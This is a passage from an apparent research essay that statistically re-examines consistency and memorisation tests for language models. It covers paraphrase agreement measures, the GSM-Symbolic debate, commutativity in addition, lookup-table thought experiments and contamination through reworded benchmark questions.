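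|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 90.5 | 90.3 | 90.3 |
| 80 | 68.0 | 65.3 | 64.0 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| 5 | 90.5 | 30.3 | 0.3 |

Errors may not spread evenly across the wrong options. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which compares the mistakes of different models, points out that ignoring the number of options amounts to assuming that every error lands on the same wrong option. This overestimates how often errors match by chance. Real errors probably fall between an even spread and a single wrong option, because some wrong options are more plausible than others.

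Tests with different numbers of options are also hard to compare. A model that guesses at random gives the same answer twice 50 percent of the time with two options and 25 percent with four. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) rescales agreement so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. An agreement rate of 60 percent then becomes 0.2 with two options and 0.47 with four. This removes the effect of the number of options but not of accuracy. A model that answers four-option questions with 95 percent accuracy, and whose two answers are independent, would still score 0.87.

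These formulas can be used to check one of the worst results in Ohmer and colleagues' study, on Olympic downhill medallists. GPT-3.5 was right 37.6 percent of the time on one wording and 31.6 percent on the other. If its answers to the two wordings were independent, they would match at most 54.6 percent of the time, even if every wrong answer named the same skier. They actually matched 61.5 percent of the time, so the two sets of answers were more closely linked than accuracy can explain.

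### Harder and easier questions

Agreement above the independence level is not evidence that a model uses the relation between two forms, because differences in difficulty between questions are enough to raise agreement. For example, a model might attempt each form separately, without connecting it to the other, and always get half of its questions right and the other half right 60 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 80 percent. Its two answers always agree in correctness on the easy questions and agree 52 percent of the time on the hard ones (0.36 + 0.16). The average agreement is 76 percent, which is 8 points above the independence level.

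Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, built their measure around this variation between questions. For each question, they write θ for the share of its paraphrases that a model answers correctly. Their consistency score, P_C, is the probability that the model is right on both of two paraphrases or wrong on both:

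P_C = E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)]

Here E means the average over all questions. The paper illustrates the score with three imaginary models, each 80 percent accurate on questions with five paraphrases. The first is right on every paraphrase of some questions and wrong on every paraphrase of the rest, so its P_C is 1 and rewording causes none of its errors. The second is right on four of the five paraphrases of every question, so its P_C is 0.68, the independence level, and all its errors probably come from the wording. The third mixes the two patterns and scores in between, as most real models do.

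The formula overstates agreement on small tests because it allows the same paraphrase to count as both members of a pair. For a model that is right on four paraphrases out of five, the formula gives 68 percent, but the model agrees on only 6 of the 10 pairs of different paraphrases, or 60 percent. The error shrinks as the number of paraphrases grows. With only two forms, a model that is right on exactly one form of every question would get a P_C of 0.5 even though its answers never agree. In that case it is better to count the agreeing pairs directly.

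P_C also shows how much of the variation in whether a model answers correctly comes from wording. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the variance of the scores, a measure of their spread, is A(1 − A). Part of this variance comes from differences between questions, and the rest, E[θ(1 − θ)], comes from differences between paraphrases of the same question. Dividing the second part by the total gives the share of variance due to paraphrasing. For the model with easy and hard questions, it is 0.12 / 0.16, or 75 percent.

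A more common way to remove the effect of accuracy is to ask how much of the possible agreement above chance a model achieves:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Statisticians call this Cohen's kappa. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used it to compare the mistakes of image-recognition systems with those of people, counting agreement when both were right or both were wrong. The correction is still needed, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), another study of vision models, notes that uncorrected overlap "mostly restates accuracy".

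Applied to P_C, the correction turns out to be the variance share in another form. Expected agreement, A² + (1 − A)², equals 1 − 2A(1 − A), so the bottom of the fraction is 2A(1 − A). The top is 2A(1 − A) − 2E[θ(1 − θ)]. Dividing gives

1 − E[θ(1 − θ)] / (A(1 − A)),

which is one minus the share of variance due to paraphrasing. For the same example, (0.76 − 0.68) / 0.32 is 0.25, and the share was 75 percent.

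The correction becomes unstable at high accuracy because it then divides by a very small number. For a model that makes 10 errors on each form across 1,000 pairs, the corrected score is 0.49 if five pairs have errors on both forms and 0.60 if six do.

### What ParaNLU found

To measure P_C, Srikanth and colleagues built ParaNLU, a set of 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems. In one type of problem, the model decides whether a new fact strengthens or weakens a conclusion. For example, if a woman is throwing a bowling ball, the fact that the ball falls in the gutter weakens the conclusion that she is getting a strike. In the other type, the model picks the more plausible of two explanations for what happened in a short story.

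Paid workers wrote the paraphrases, and one of the researchers checked them all. A paraphrase could change the meaning slightly as long as the logic and the correct answer stayed the same. For example, "The man got a discount" could become "The man saved 10% with a coupon". These sentences are not strictly equivalent, so ParaNLU tests a bit more than whether a model recognises the same meaning in other words.

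The table gives results for one of ParaNLU's four collections, where the task is to judge whether a new fact strengthens or weakens a conclusion about a scene. Accuracy and P_C are the paper's figures, adjusted for how it sampled problems. The last two columns are calculated from these using the formulas above.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | P_C (%) | Independence level (%) | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
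| Bag of words | 52.6 | 80.9 | 50.1 | 0.62 |
| BiLSTM | 60.4 | 74.2 | 52.2 | 0.46 |
| RoBERTa | 84.6 | 90.1 | 73.9 | 0.62 |
| DeBERTa | 80.5 | 84.1 | 68.6 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 51.3 | 88.0 | 50.0 | 0.76 |

RoBERTa's P_C is 90 percent, but accuracy alone would have produced 74 percent, and rewording accounts for 38 percent of the variance in its correctness. These models are old and fairly small, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the pattern is odd. The bag-of-words model, which uses short runs of words and was barely better than chance, has the same corrected score as RoBERTa. GPT-3 Curie was no better than chance and has the highest corrected score.

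The paper's training experiments suggest why. Pretraining RoBERTa on more text raised both its accuracy and its P_C, while fine-tuning it on more examples of the task raised its accuracy but lowered its P_C. Models fine-tuned on 5 percent or less of the examples were highly consistent because they gave the same answer to every problem, and they began giving inconsistent answers only once they had learned to tell problems apart.

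The researchers also generated 7,295 paraphrases automatically, and RoBERTa was more consistent on these than on the human-written ones in three of the four collections. The human paraphrases differed more from the originals in vocabulary and grammar, so a test that relies on machine paraphrases may well overstate consistency.

### Constant answers

Correcting for accuracy does not expose a model that gives one answer to everything. The Electra model that called every pair of sentences "equivalent" was right 68.4 percent of the time, because that was the correct answer that often. At that accuracy, independent answers would agree 57 percent of the time. Electra's answers agreed 100 percent of the time, so its corrected score is a perfect 1. It is always right on one set of questions and always wrong on the rest, so it looks the same as a model with firm knowledge of some questions and none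 of the others.

One solution is to apply Cohen's kappa to the answers themselves rather than to whether they are correct. Expected agreement then depends on how often the model gives each answer. For Electra, expected agreement is 100 percent, so the formula divides zero by zero and produces no score that could be misread.

Caspar Oesterheld faced the same problem with numerical ratings. He wanted to know whether consistency could indicate how good a model is at philosophy, where people often cannot agree on an answer key. He had models rate critiques of arguments on conceptual topics from the LMCA dataset, and compared the ratings with those for 398 lightly reworded versions. Some of his randomly generated prompts contained only examples with very low ratings. A model that followed such a prompt might rate everything low and so look extremely consistent.

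His remedy was to divide the squared difference between a pair's average ratings by the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset. He estimated the squared difference from 20 to 40 ratings of each wording, subtracting a term for random noise, which would otherwise make two equal averages look different. A model gains nothing by rating everything around 0.2, because the variance shrinks as well. This is similar to the variance share for paraphrasing, which also compares variation within a question with total variation. Oesterheld points out the flaw that a model can increase its variance by giving many 0s and 1s, which doesn't make consistency any harder.

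He then checked whether less consistent models also ranked critiques in the wrong order more often. Across 32 models, the correlation between inconsistency and error was 0.38, which means that the two measures shared about 14 percent of their variation (0.38 squared). He had excluded one model that was about ten times as inconsistent as the next. Including it lowered the correlation to 0.19, which was not statistically significant. A rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, barely changed (0.36 without the model and 0.35 with it). GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent. Someone who had studied similar questions commented that consistency clearly rises with general capability, which could explain much of the correlation.

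Oesterheld's other experiment largely avoids that objection because it stays within a single model. He ran GPT-5 Nano with 116 random combinations of prompt and temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The correlation between consistency and competence was 0.24, statistically significant but equivalent to only 6 percent shared variation. A similar experiment with Claude Haiku 3 found almost no correlation (0.03). His measurements were noisy, which tends to weaken correlations, so more samples might reveal a stronger one. So far, consistency is a poor guide to which prompt makes a model more competent.

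### Why some right answers don't survive a second form

Researchers who suspect memorisation often take the questions that a model got right and see how many it still gets right in a new form. Some loss is almost inevitable. A share E[θ] of all questions come out right in the original form, and a share E[θ²] come out right in both. Among questions first answered correctly, accuracy on the second form is therefore

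E[θ²] / E[θ].

For the model with easy and hard questions, this is 0.68 / 0.8, or 85 percent. Its score on the selected questions falls from 100 to 85 percent, even though it has memorised nothing and is 80 percent accurate on both forms. If every question were equally hard, the score would fall to 80 percent. It stays at 100 percent only if every θ is 0 or 1. The drop is a selection effect. The selected questions include some that the model got right by luck, and it gets some of those wrong on a new attempt.

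Of the questions the model first got wrong, it gets 60 percent right on the second form. Overall, 12 percent of all questions go from right to wrong and 12 percent go from wrong to right. Scores that count only losses, such as the memorisation score LiMem, need an estimate of the loss to expect without memorisation. A tester could get one by taking the questions a model got right in one newly written form and trying them in another new form, since the model can't have memorised either.

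### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

The best-known argument about how much change to expect by chance concerns *GSM-Symbolic*, a benchmark from researchers at Apple (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times. They then gave 25 models the original questions and the 50 new versions of the 100-question test. New numbers usually change the answer, so most of the variants are not equivalent to the originals, but telling a real drop in accuracy from chance is the same problem here as in a consistency test.

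Most models did worse on the new versions. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88 to 82.1 percent and Gemma 2 9B from 87 to 79.1 percent, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 95 to 94.9 percent. The paper emphasised that a model's original score was often more than one standard deviation above its average on the new versions. It suggested contamination as one explanation, and hypothesised that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

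Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, replied that nobody had checked whether the drops were larger than chance would produce. If a model has an 88 percent chance of getting any question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, so any score from 82 to 94 would be unremarkable. One standard deviation is a low threshold, since about a third of results on a bell curve fall farther than that from the centre.

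They tested each model separately and found that 3 of the 25 did significantly worse on the new questions and 1 did significantly better. Two of these four results, those for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, are doubtful. The original paper's table gives both models exactly the same GSM-Symbolic scores as their instruction-tuned versions (25.6 and 74.6 percent, respectively), which looks like a copying error.

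The lack of a significant result for the other 21 doesn't show that their scores held steady, because a hundred original questions are too few to detect a five-point drop reliably. Ivanova and colleagues also had no results for individual questions, so they couldn't compare each original with its own variants. When they looked at seven models together, the evidence for a drop was weak but not negligible (p = 0.047 for one choice of seven and 0.078 for another).

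They also found that a real drop could occur without memorisation, because adding larger numbers is harder. In the paper's example template, the original problem had 62 toys, but the new versions had between 100 and 500. From a separate test of Phi-3.5-mini's addition, they estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower its accuracy by 4.5 points, not far from its actual drop of 5.9. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the estimate was only 0.8 points. Because this was a single template, the calculation shows only that number size could matter.

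Mirzadeh and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. They ran their own test and found significant differences for nearly every model, but this test treats the score on the 100 original questions as exact. They accept that the results are not significant under their critics' assumptions. They mainly disagree about what to expect from a reasoner. They argue that someone who really understands a problem should get it right every time, whatever the names in it. They therefore took the questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly and changed only the names. They expected the model to score 100 percent, but it scored lower.

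Because of the selection effect, that expectation holds only if the model never slips. They concede that even people slip occasionally, but think this is very rare on problems this simple. The result does show that Gemma 2 9B is unreliable on some problems. But a careless reasoner would also fall short of 100 percent, so the result is poor evidence of pattern-matching in particular.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test on 20 of the models and kept the answers to individual questions. They used a statistical method that allows each template its own level of difficulty. Eight models' results changed significantly. With 20 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, we would expect about one false alarm, so some of the drops are almost certainly real. They also confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers. After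 they allowed for this, the changes in four of the eight models were no longer significant. For two others, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, they could find no explanation except patterns learned from training data. All the models they tested had fewer than 30 billion parameters and dated from the original study.

One result in *GSM-Symbolic* easily holds up against the statistical objection. The researchers added an irrelevant remark to each problem, for example that five of the kiwis Oliver picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. GPT-4o's score fell to 63.1 percent, and Ivanova and colleagues found a significant drop for all 25 models.

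But flawed questions can also cause a significant drop. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this part with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks, and the drop was about as large as before. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each remark was truly irrelevant and approved only 117 of 945. For example, a reasonable person might adjust the total on reading that three of a player's baskets had been reclassified as two-pointers. On the 117 approved questions, the models lost between 0 and 2 points. The filter was a matter of judgement, and the other model that checked the remarks approved about three times as many, but the losses were statistically indistinguishable from zero on both selections.

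## Adding two numbers in either order

The most direct test of whether models treat A + B and B + A as the same sum comes from Yan and colleagues, who presented it at a language processing conference in November 2025. They concluded that models rely on familiar patterns of digits rather than a grasp of addition. But we would also expect much of their evidence, including most of the failures on swapped sums, from a model that works out each sum separately and makes mistakes.

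### How the test works

The researchers assembled 100,000 sums of two whole numbers between 0 and 2^64, a 20-digit number. They used every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, pairs of numbers with equal length from 3 to 20 digits, and some extra pairs of very large numbers. The set includes each sum in both orders, giving 50,000 pairs of sums. The main results cover 12 models, and an appendix adds more than two dozen others.

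The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, so models could write out their working before answering. Most of the open models answered each sum ten times at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves a fair amount of randomness in the output. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and some other costly models answered only a tenth of the sums, once each.

According to Yan and colleagues, a model that has learned the rule of addition should pass three tests. It should give the same answer when the two numbers swap places, do as well with invented symbols as with digits, and never become more accurate as the numbers get longer.

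In the first test, the model received the two orders as separate questions. It could not see its answer to one when answering the other, so the test shows whether the answers agree but gives the model little opportunity to use the fact that they must agree.

### Swapped sums

A violation is a pair in which the model gets one order right and the other wrong. According to the paper's abstract, models violated commutativity in up to 20 percent of cases. However, 20 percent is roughly the average for three small models at temperature 0 (21.8 percent), and the worst of them reached 26.6 percent.

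If a model works out each order independently, the chance that it gets A + B right and B + A wrong is its accuracy times its error rate. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, got 83.0 percent of the sums right. Multiplying 0.83 by 0.17 gives 0.141, so we should expect 7,055 violations in the 50,000 pairs. In the table below, the "expected" column repeats this calculation for the other models, and the last three columns are the paper's counts. A pair counted as a violation if it failed in at least five of ten runs or, in the last column, in all ten.

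| Model | Accuracy (%) | Expected | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.7, all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0 | 11,046 | 11,918 | 1,678 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3 | 12,278 | 13,324 | 3,232 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 7,055 | 7,442 | 3,961 | 151 |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.2 | 10,666 | not run | 5,402 | 432 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.6 | 9,951 | not run | 4,546 | 253 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6 | 8,110 | not run | 5,086 | 1,771 |
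| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1 | 1,888 | not run | 812 | 25 |

At temperature 0, the three small models had only 5 to 9 percent more violations than expected. A model that got A + B right was about as likely to get B + A wrong as to get any other sum wrong. The violation counts were high mainly because these models were bad at adding.

This comparison is rough. The paper's table caption defines a violation as getting A + B right and B + A wrong, but the main text also includes the reverse. If the counts cover both directions, the expected number of violations doubles, and the models contradicted themselves only about half as often as they would have if their answers were independent. That result is more favourable to the models, so it doesn't support the paper's argument. The accuracies also seem to come from runs at temperature 0.7, while the counts that match the predictions come from temperature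 0.

A mix of easy and hard sums also produces fewer mismatches than sums of equal difficulty, and Qwen2.5-7B got 99.6 percent of two-digit sums right but only 57.7 percent of 20-digit ones. If every length counted equally, this mix would lower the expected number of mismatches by about 12 percent, to roughly 6,200. The reported 7,442 is 20 percent above that, so order may have a modest effect.

At temperature 0, requiring a violation to occur in all ten runs instead of five cut Qwen2.5-7B's count from 7,442 to 3,402 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 13,324 to 4,546. This is also a bit odd, because with the randomness off, ten runs should nearly always give the same answer. Something other than the order of the numbers was changing the answers from one run to the next.

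Qwen2.5-72B had 812 violations at temperature 0.7, far below the expected 1,888, but this does not show that it uses the relation between the two orders. The expected number assumes a single run, while a violation at this temperature requires five failures in ten runs, which filters out many one-off slips. Every model's count at this temperature is well below the expected number.

Yan and colleagues also point out that larger Llama models sometimes had more violations than smaller ones, and they take this as a sign that size does not bring understanding. But larger models could have more violations simply because they add more accurately. To violate commutativity in all ten runs, a model must get one order right ten times in a row. A model with a 70 percent chance of getting a sum right will do that about 3 percent of the time, while one with a 33 percent chance will do it about once in 65,000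 attempts. Llama 3 8B was too unreliable to have many violations of this kind.

These persistent violations are nonetheless the best evidence in the study that order affects the models. If swapping the numbers made no difference to a model's chance of success, the probability of ten right answers one way and ten wrong answers the other would be at most (1/4)^10, about one in a million. Luck would be unlikely to produce even one such pair among 50,000, but Llama 3.3 70B had 1,771. So for about 3.5 percent of pairs, swapping the numbers apparently made a model that was consistently right consistently wrong. This inconsistency is real, but much rarer than the headline figure suggests. It doesn't show whether the model has learned that order is irrelevant, because a calculator that sometimes misread its first number would produce the same result.

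Violations were much rarer when letters replaced the digits, but this isn't evidence of greater consistency. Qwen2.5-7B had 302 violations at temperature 0.7, compared with 3,961 for ordinary digits, but it got only 0.58 percent of the letter sums right, and a violation requires one right answer. Over 50,000 pairs, that accuracy gives about 290 right answers to A + B, so 302 is about as many one-way violations as the model could have had.

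### Letters in place of digits

For the second test, the researchers replaced each digit with an arbitrary symbol, using ten different assignments. In one, the digits 0 to 9 become u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c, so 1996 + 126 becomes dcce + dae. The prompt includes a table of letter sums, such as e + e = da, instructions for adding by columns and carrying, and two worked examples, but not which letter stands for which digit.

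| Model | Digits (%) | Letters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.81 | 7.51 |
| GPT-4o | 93.39 | 9.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.92 | 16.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 99.16 | 55.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.63 | 4.01 |
| Llama 70B, trained to reason | 74.19 | 27.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.34 | 0.57 |
| Llama 8B, trained to reason | 53.23 | 10.97 |

The abstract gives 7.5 percent as the maximum accuracy with symbols, but several models other than Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher. Still, every model did far worse with letters than with digits. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models have learned digit patterns rather than an abstract rule.

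The prompt also contains a small, unscored test of commutativity. Its table lists each pair of letters only once, so it includes a + d but not d + a. To look up d + a, a model has to treat it as equal to a + d. Both worked examples use only pairs in the listed order. Some wrong answers may therefore be failures to apply commutativity, but the study can't separate them from other mistakes.

The larger difficulty is that a letter sum tests whether a model can avoid errors over many steps, as well as whether it knows how to add. The model must look up an unfamiliar table for each column, keep track of the carries and get every column right. If it gets each column right 75 percent of the time, it will solve 56 percent of two-digit sums but under half a percent of 19-digit ones. One set of results for Qwen2.5-7B follows this pattern closely. The last column below uses the middle length of each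 group.

| Digits in each number | Reported accuracy with letters (%) | Predicted from 75 percent per column (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 55.4 | 56.3 |
| 4–6 | 24.3 | 23.7 |
| 7–9 | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| 10–12 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| 13–16 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 18–20 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

We would see this if the model followed the column method but got a quarter of the columns wrong. However, another table in the paper gives the same model 29 percent on the shortest letter sums and almost nothing on the rest. Neither set of scores fits easily with the model's overall score of 0.58 percent, unless the letter test consisted almost entirely of long sums. The close match is therefore at most weak evidence that the model used the column method.

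*Semantic Deception* avoids much of this burden. Its sums had only three to five digits, and its prompt included a dictionary that linked each symbol to a digit. It reports that GPT-4o got 94 percent right and DeepSeek-V3 100 percent when the symbols were meaningless strings of letters. The same models scored 10 and 16 percent in Yan and colleagues' test. They could have translated the symbols back into digits before adding, so the result doesn't show that they have a rule independent of notation. But a person given the dictionary would also translate the symbols, and we wouldn't usually conclude that the person didn't understand addition.

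Familiar meanings can also get in the way. In one version of *Semantic Deception*, the symbols were words that formed a question, so that "what is the capital of France, answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071. GPT-4o always attempted the sum when the symbols formed a question of this kind but got only 40 percent right, while o1, a model trained to reason at length, got 94 percent. (The paper gives DeepSeek-R1 exactly the same scores as GPT-4o on four of the five kinds of symbol, which may be a copying error.)

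Yan and colleagues found something similar when they replaced digits with other digits, so that 0 might mean 1. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the shortest sums was 1.3 percent, against 55.4 percent when letters stood for digits. The arithmetic was no harder, so the digits' usual meanings apparently interfered. This supports the researchers' view that the model's skill is tied to familiar notation, but such interference is a different problem from having no rule.

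### What further training changed

A version of Llama 70B trained to reason got 27 percent of the letter sums right, compared with 4 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, but it did slightly worse with ordinary digits. Yan and colleagues suggest that such training helps a model abstract the principles of addition. It might equally help the model keep track of its place in a long procedure. The drop in accuracy on ordinary sums fits the second explanation somewhat better, since a model that understood addition better should not get worse at it.

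The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on sums. Training on ordinary digits raised its accuracy with digits from 83.0 to 97.2 percent and lowered its accuracy with letters from 0.58 percent to zero. Training on letters raised its accuracy with letters to 30.7 percent and lowered its accuracy with digits to zero. The letter training probably changed how the model responds to any sum, perhaps by making it answer in letters, rather than erasing its knowledge of ordinary addition. If so, a score of zero on the untrained notation is weak evidence of what the model knows.

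(The 97.2 percent may be flattering. If the researchers divided the sums at random, about 80 percent of the test sums had their swapped partner in the training data.)

One of the fine-tuning results does favour the paper's conclusion. The model trained on letters got 96.9 percent of the shortest letter sums right, which implies about 98 percent accuracy per column. At that rate, it should have solved about 84 percent of 11-digit sums, but it solved only 1.2 percent of sums with 10 to 12 digits and none of the longer ones. A constant error rate per column can't explain such a steep fall, so the model had probably learned a method that worked only for short sums.

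The paper also reports that models did worse when the prompt explained the rules. When the prompt described column addition and gave worked examples, Qwen2.5-7B's score for carrying fell from 74 percent to between 38 and 55 percent, depending on the examples. Another model, Phi-4, assigned these scores by reading the written working. It marked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's column additions correct only 82 percent of the time, though 99.8 percent of Sonnet's final answers were right. So the scores probably depend a good deal on how a model sets out its working.

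### Longer numbers

The third test checks whether accuracy falls and then recovers as numbers get longer. Yan and colleagues report that many models got worse at 4 to 6 digits, improved at 8 to 10 and then declined again. They argue that a model using one general method should not show this pattern, so these models must be relying on tricks specific to certain lengths.

Their detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B barely show such a recovery. Accuracy falls from 99.6 percent at two digits to 79.2 percent at nine, stays close to 79 percent up to 13 digits and drops to 51.5 percent at 19. It then rises to 57.7 percent at 20 digits, the only sizeable increase.

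Some other models do have uneven accuracy, but it can come from the way they read numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and told them to write just the answer. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. It reads numbers in chunks, called tokens, of three digits each, with a shorter one at the end if any digits are left over. Many of its errors came from misaligning the two numbers, as if it had shifted one sideways before adding. A person who knew the rule for addition could make the same mistake by lining up the columns badly.

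Claude Opus 4.1 more often made errors on borderline carries, carrying when a column added up to 9 or failing to carry when it added up to 10. Bie and colleagues found that these errors were largely independent. If a sum has n borderline columns and the model fails on each with probability p, it gets them all right with probability (1 − p)^n.

This bears on the swapped sums as well. Changing the order of the numbers leaves every column total the same, so both orders contain the same borderline columns. A model that slips on them at random will sometimes get one order right and the other wrong, in about the numbers that independence predicts for sums of that difficulty. (Bie and colleagues did not test swapped pairs, and their models were different, so this is only a possible explanation of the earlier counts.)

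In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) make a more basic objection to tests at familiar lengths. They borrow the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. That person might have been using "quus", an operation that matches addition for those numbers and gives 5 otherwise, because their past answers would fit either rule. Barman and colleagues report that models added almost perfectly up to the lengths in their training but that accuracy collapsed beyond them, much as it would for someone using quus. Right answers at untrained lengths are better evidence of a general method, although no finite number of them rules out every version of quus.

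### Newer models

Most of the models in Yan and colleagues' study date from 2024 and early 2025, and the best current ones are far better at adding. In October 2026, Mohsenvand (*Sketchpad*, 2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon 20 sums at each of several lengths. All three got every sum of 10, 30 and 100 digits right. Their errors began at 300 digits, but GPT-6.1 Sol still got 19 of 20 right at 1,000 digits. Some open models still did poorly. For example, gpt-oss-120b solved only half of the 100-digit sums, though nine of its ten failures occurred because it ran out of space to write.

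These models reasoned at length before answering, which probably explains part of the improvement over Bie and colleagues' results. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) compared two settings of Gemini 3 on basic number tasks. On unusually long numbers, more reasoning raised accuracy from 63.4 to 85.0 percent.

The strongest models now do sums of up to 20 digits so accurately that swapping the numbers is no longer much of a test. A harder version would need much longer numbers or a less familiar notation.

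Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, tried the second approach with eight open reasoning models. The models added in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6 and carries at seven instead of ten. A small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters got 8 percent of three-digit sums right on its first attempt. Given 32 attempts at each sum, it solved 98 percent. An 8 percent chance of success on each attempt would lead it to solve about 93 percent, so the result is what we would expect from a model that could do nearly all of the sums, but very unreliably. Random guessing among hundreds of possible answers would score far lower.

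Base 7 changes the carrying rule but keeps the familiar digits, so it differs from replacing digits with letters. None of these newer studies repeated the letter test on the latest models. Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 56 percent on it, and later models would very probably do better.

Mohsenvand's own system adds perfectly in either order. It uses a small model trained to add a single column, and an ordinary program that moves the model from one column to the next. There are only 242 possible columns, counting blanks and carries, and the model passed a check on all of them. Provided the program works correctly, the system will therefore get every sum right, whatever its length. 5 above 6 and 6 above 5 are separate columns, each with its own answer to learn. The system would pass any test of swapped sums, although nobody taught it that the two columns are related.

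## How memorised answers pass a consistency test

Mohsenvand's system stored an answer for every possible column, but it still needed a program to carry digits from one column to the next. A simpler system could store the answer to every sum instead.

### A table of 10,000 sums

The whole numbers from 0 to 99 make 10,000 ordered sums. A program could hold a table with one entry for each, find the entry labelled "47 + 38" and print 85. If every entry is right, the program agrees with itself on all 4,950 pairs of swapped sums. (The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that held whole conversations in this way.)

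Nothing in this ordered table connects 47 + 38 to 38 + 47. If somebody changed the entry for 47 + 38 to 86, the entry for 38 + 47 would still be 85.

Another program could store only 5,050 entries by putting the larger number first before each lookup. It turns 38 + 47 into 47 + 38 and prints the one stored answer, so changing that entry to 86 would change both results. Under the working definition given earlier, this sorted table counts as grasping commutativity within its range, because it applies its answer for A + B to a B + A that it has never stored, but it still can't add. The two programs give identical output on all 10,000 sums, so no test confined to those sums can distinguish them.

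Missing entries can distinguish the ordered table from the sorted one. Suppose we delete 1,000 entries at random from the ordered table, and the program gives a wrong answer whenever an entry is missing. Both entries survive in 81 percent of pairs (0.9 × 0.9), and both are missing in 1 percent. In the other 18 percent, or about 890 pairs, the program gets one order right and the other wrong. Its agreement in correctness is therefore 82 percent, as expected if the two answers were independent and each 90 percent accurate. Deleting a tenth of the sorted table also lowers accuracy to about 90 percent, but agreement stays at 100 percent because the two orders of a sum are always both right or both wrong.

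| Entries kept in the ordered table (%) | Pairs with both stored (%) | Pairs with one stored (%) | Pairs with neither stored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 99 | 98.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 90 | 81.0 | 18.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |

A nearly complete table of memorised answers is hard to detect. If it contains 99.9 percent of the entries, a tester who tries 100 random pairs has an 82 percent chance of finding no mismatch.

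The calculation also assumes that the gaps fall at random, which is probably not true of real training data. A developer who fine-tunes a model on sums written in both orders adds both entries for each sum or neither. An ordered table built from such data would fail on both orders together, as the sorted table does.

A slightly more complex program could fill its own gaps. If the entry for 47 + 38 is missing, it could look up 47 + 37 = 84 and add 1. Most entries have four such neighbours, and if a tenth of the table is missing, the chance that all four are gone is about 1 in 10,000. The program would fill almost all of its 1,000 gaps and pass the swap test again, even though no step in it relates 47 + 38 to 38 + 47.

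Storing sums doesn't work for long numbers. There are 10^20 whole numbers with up to 20 digits, so there are 10^40 ordered pairs. Even 100 trillion training examples, each a different 20-digit sum, would cover only one pair in 10^26. Sorting each pair only halves the size of the table. A program that relied on stored sums would get practically every random 20-digit sum wrong in both orders.

So a model that gets many random 20-digit sums right can't be using a complete table. It may still be using a small table of single columns, as Mohsenvand's system does. People who memorised single-digit sums at school add in much the same way.

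### Stored answers to reworded questions

Language models do not store questions and answers as literally as the table stores sums, so a model may still find a memorised answer when a question is reworded. If they were that literal, a reworded question would have no entry to match, and ordinary questions would be safer to test with than short sums, because nobody can list every wording of a question in advance.

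Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed this by training models on reworded test questions and then testing them on the originals. A strong language model, such as GPT-4, reworded each question and tried again if a standard filter, which typically looks for long runs of identical text, could still match the result to the original. In one problem, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day", and the rest changed in the same way. The numbers and the answer stayed the same, but a filter that looks for ten matching words in a row found no match.

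| Benchmark and model | Before (%) | Trained on rewordings (%) | Trained on the test itself (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 86.7 | 100 |
| GSM8K, Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 | 100 |
| MMLU, Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 | 100 |
| HumanEval (programming), CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 | 100 |

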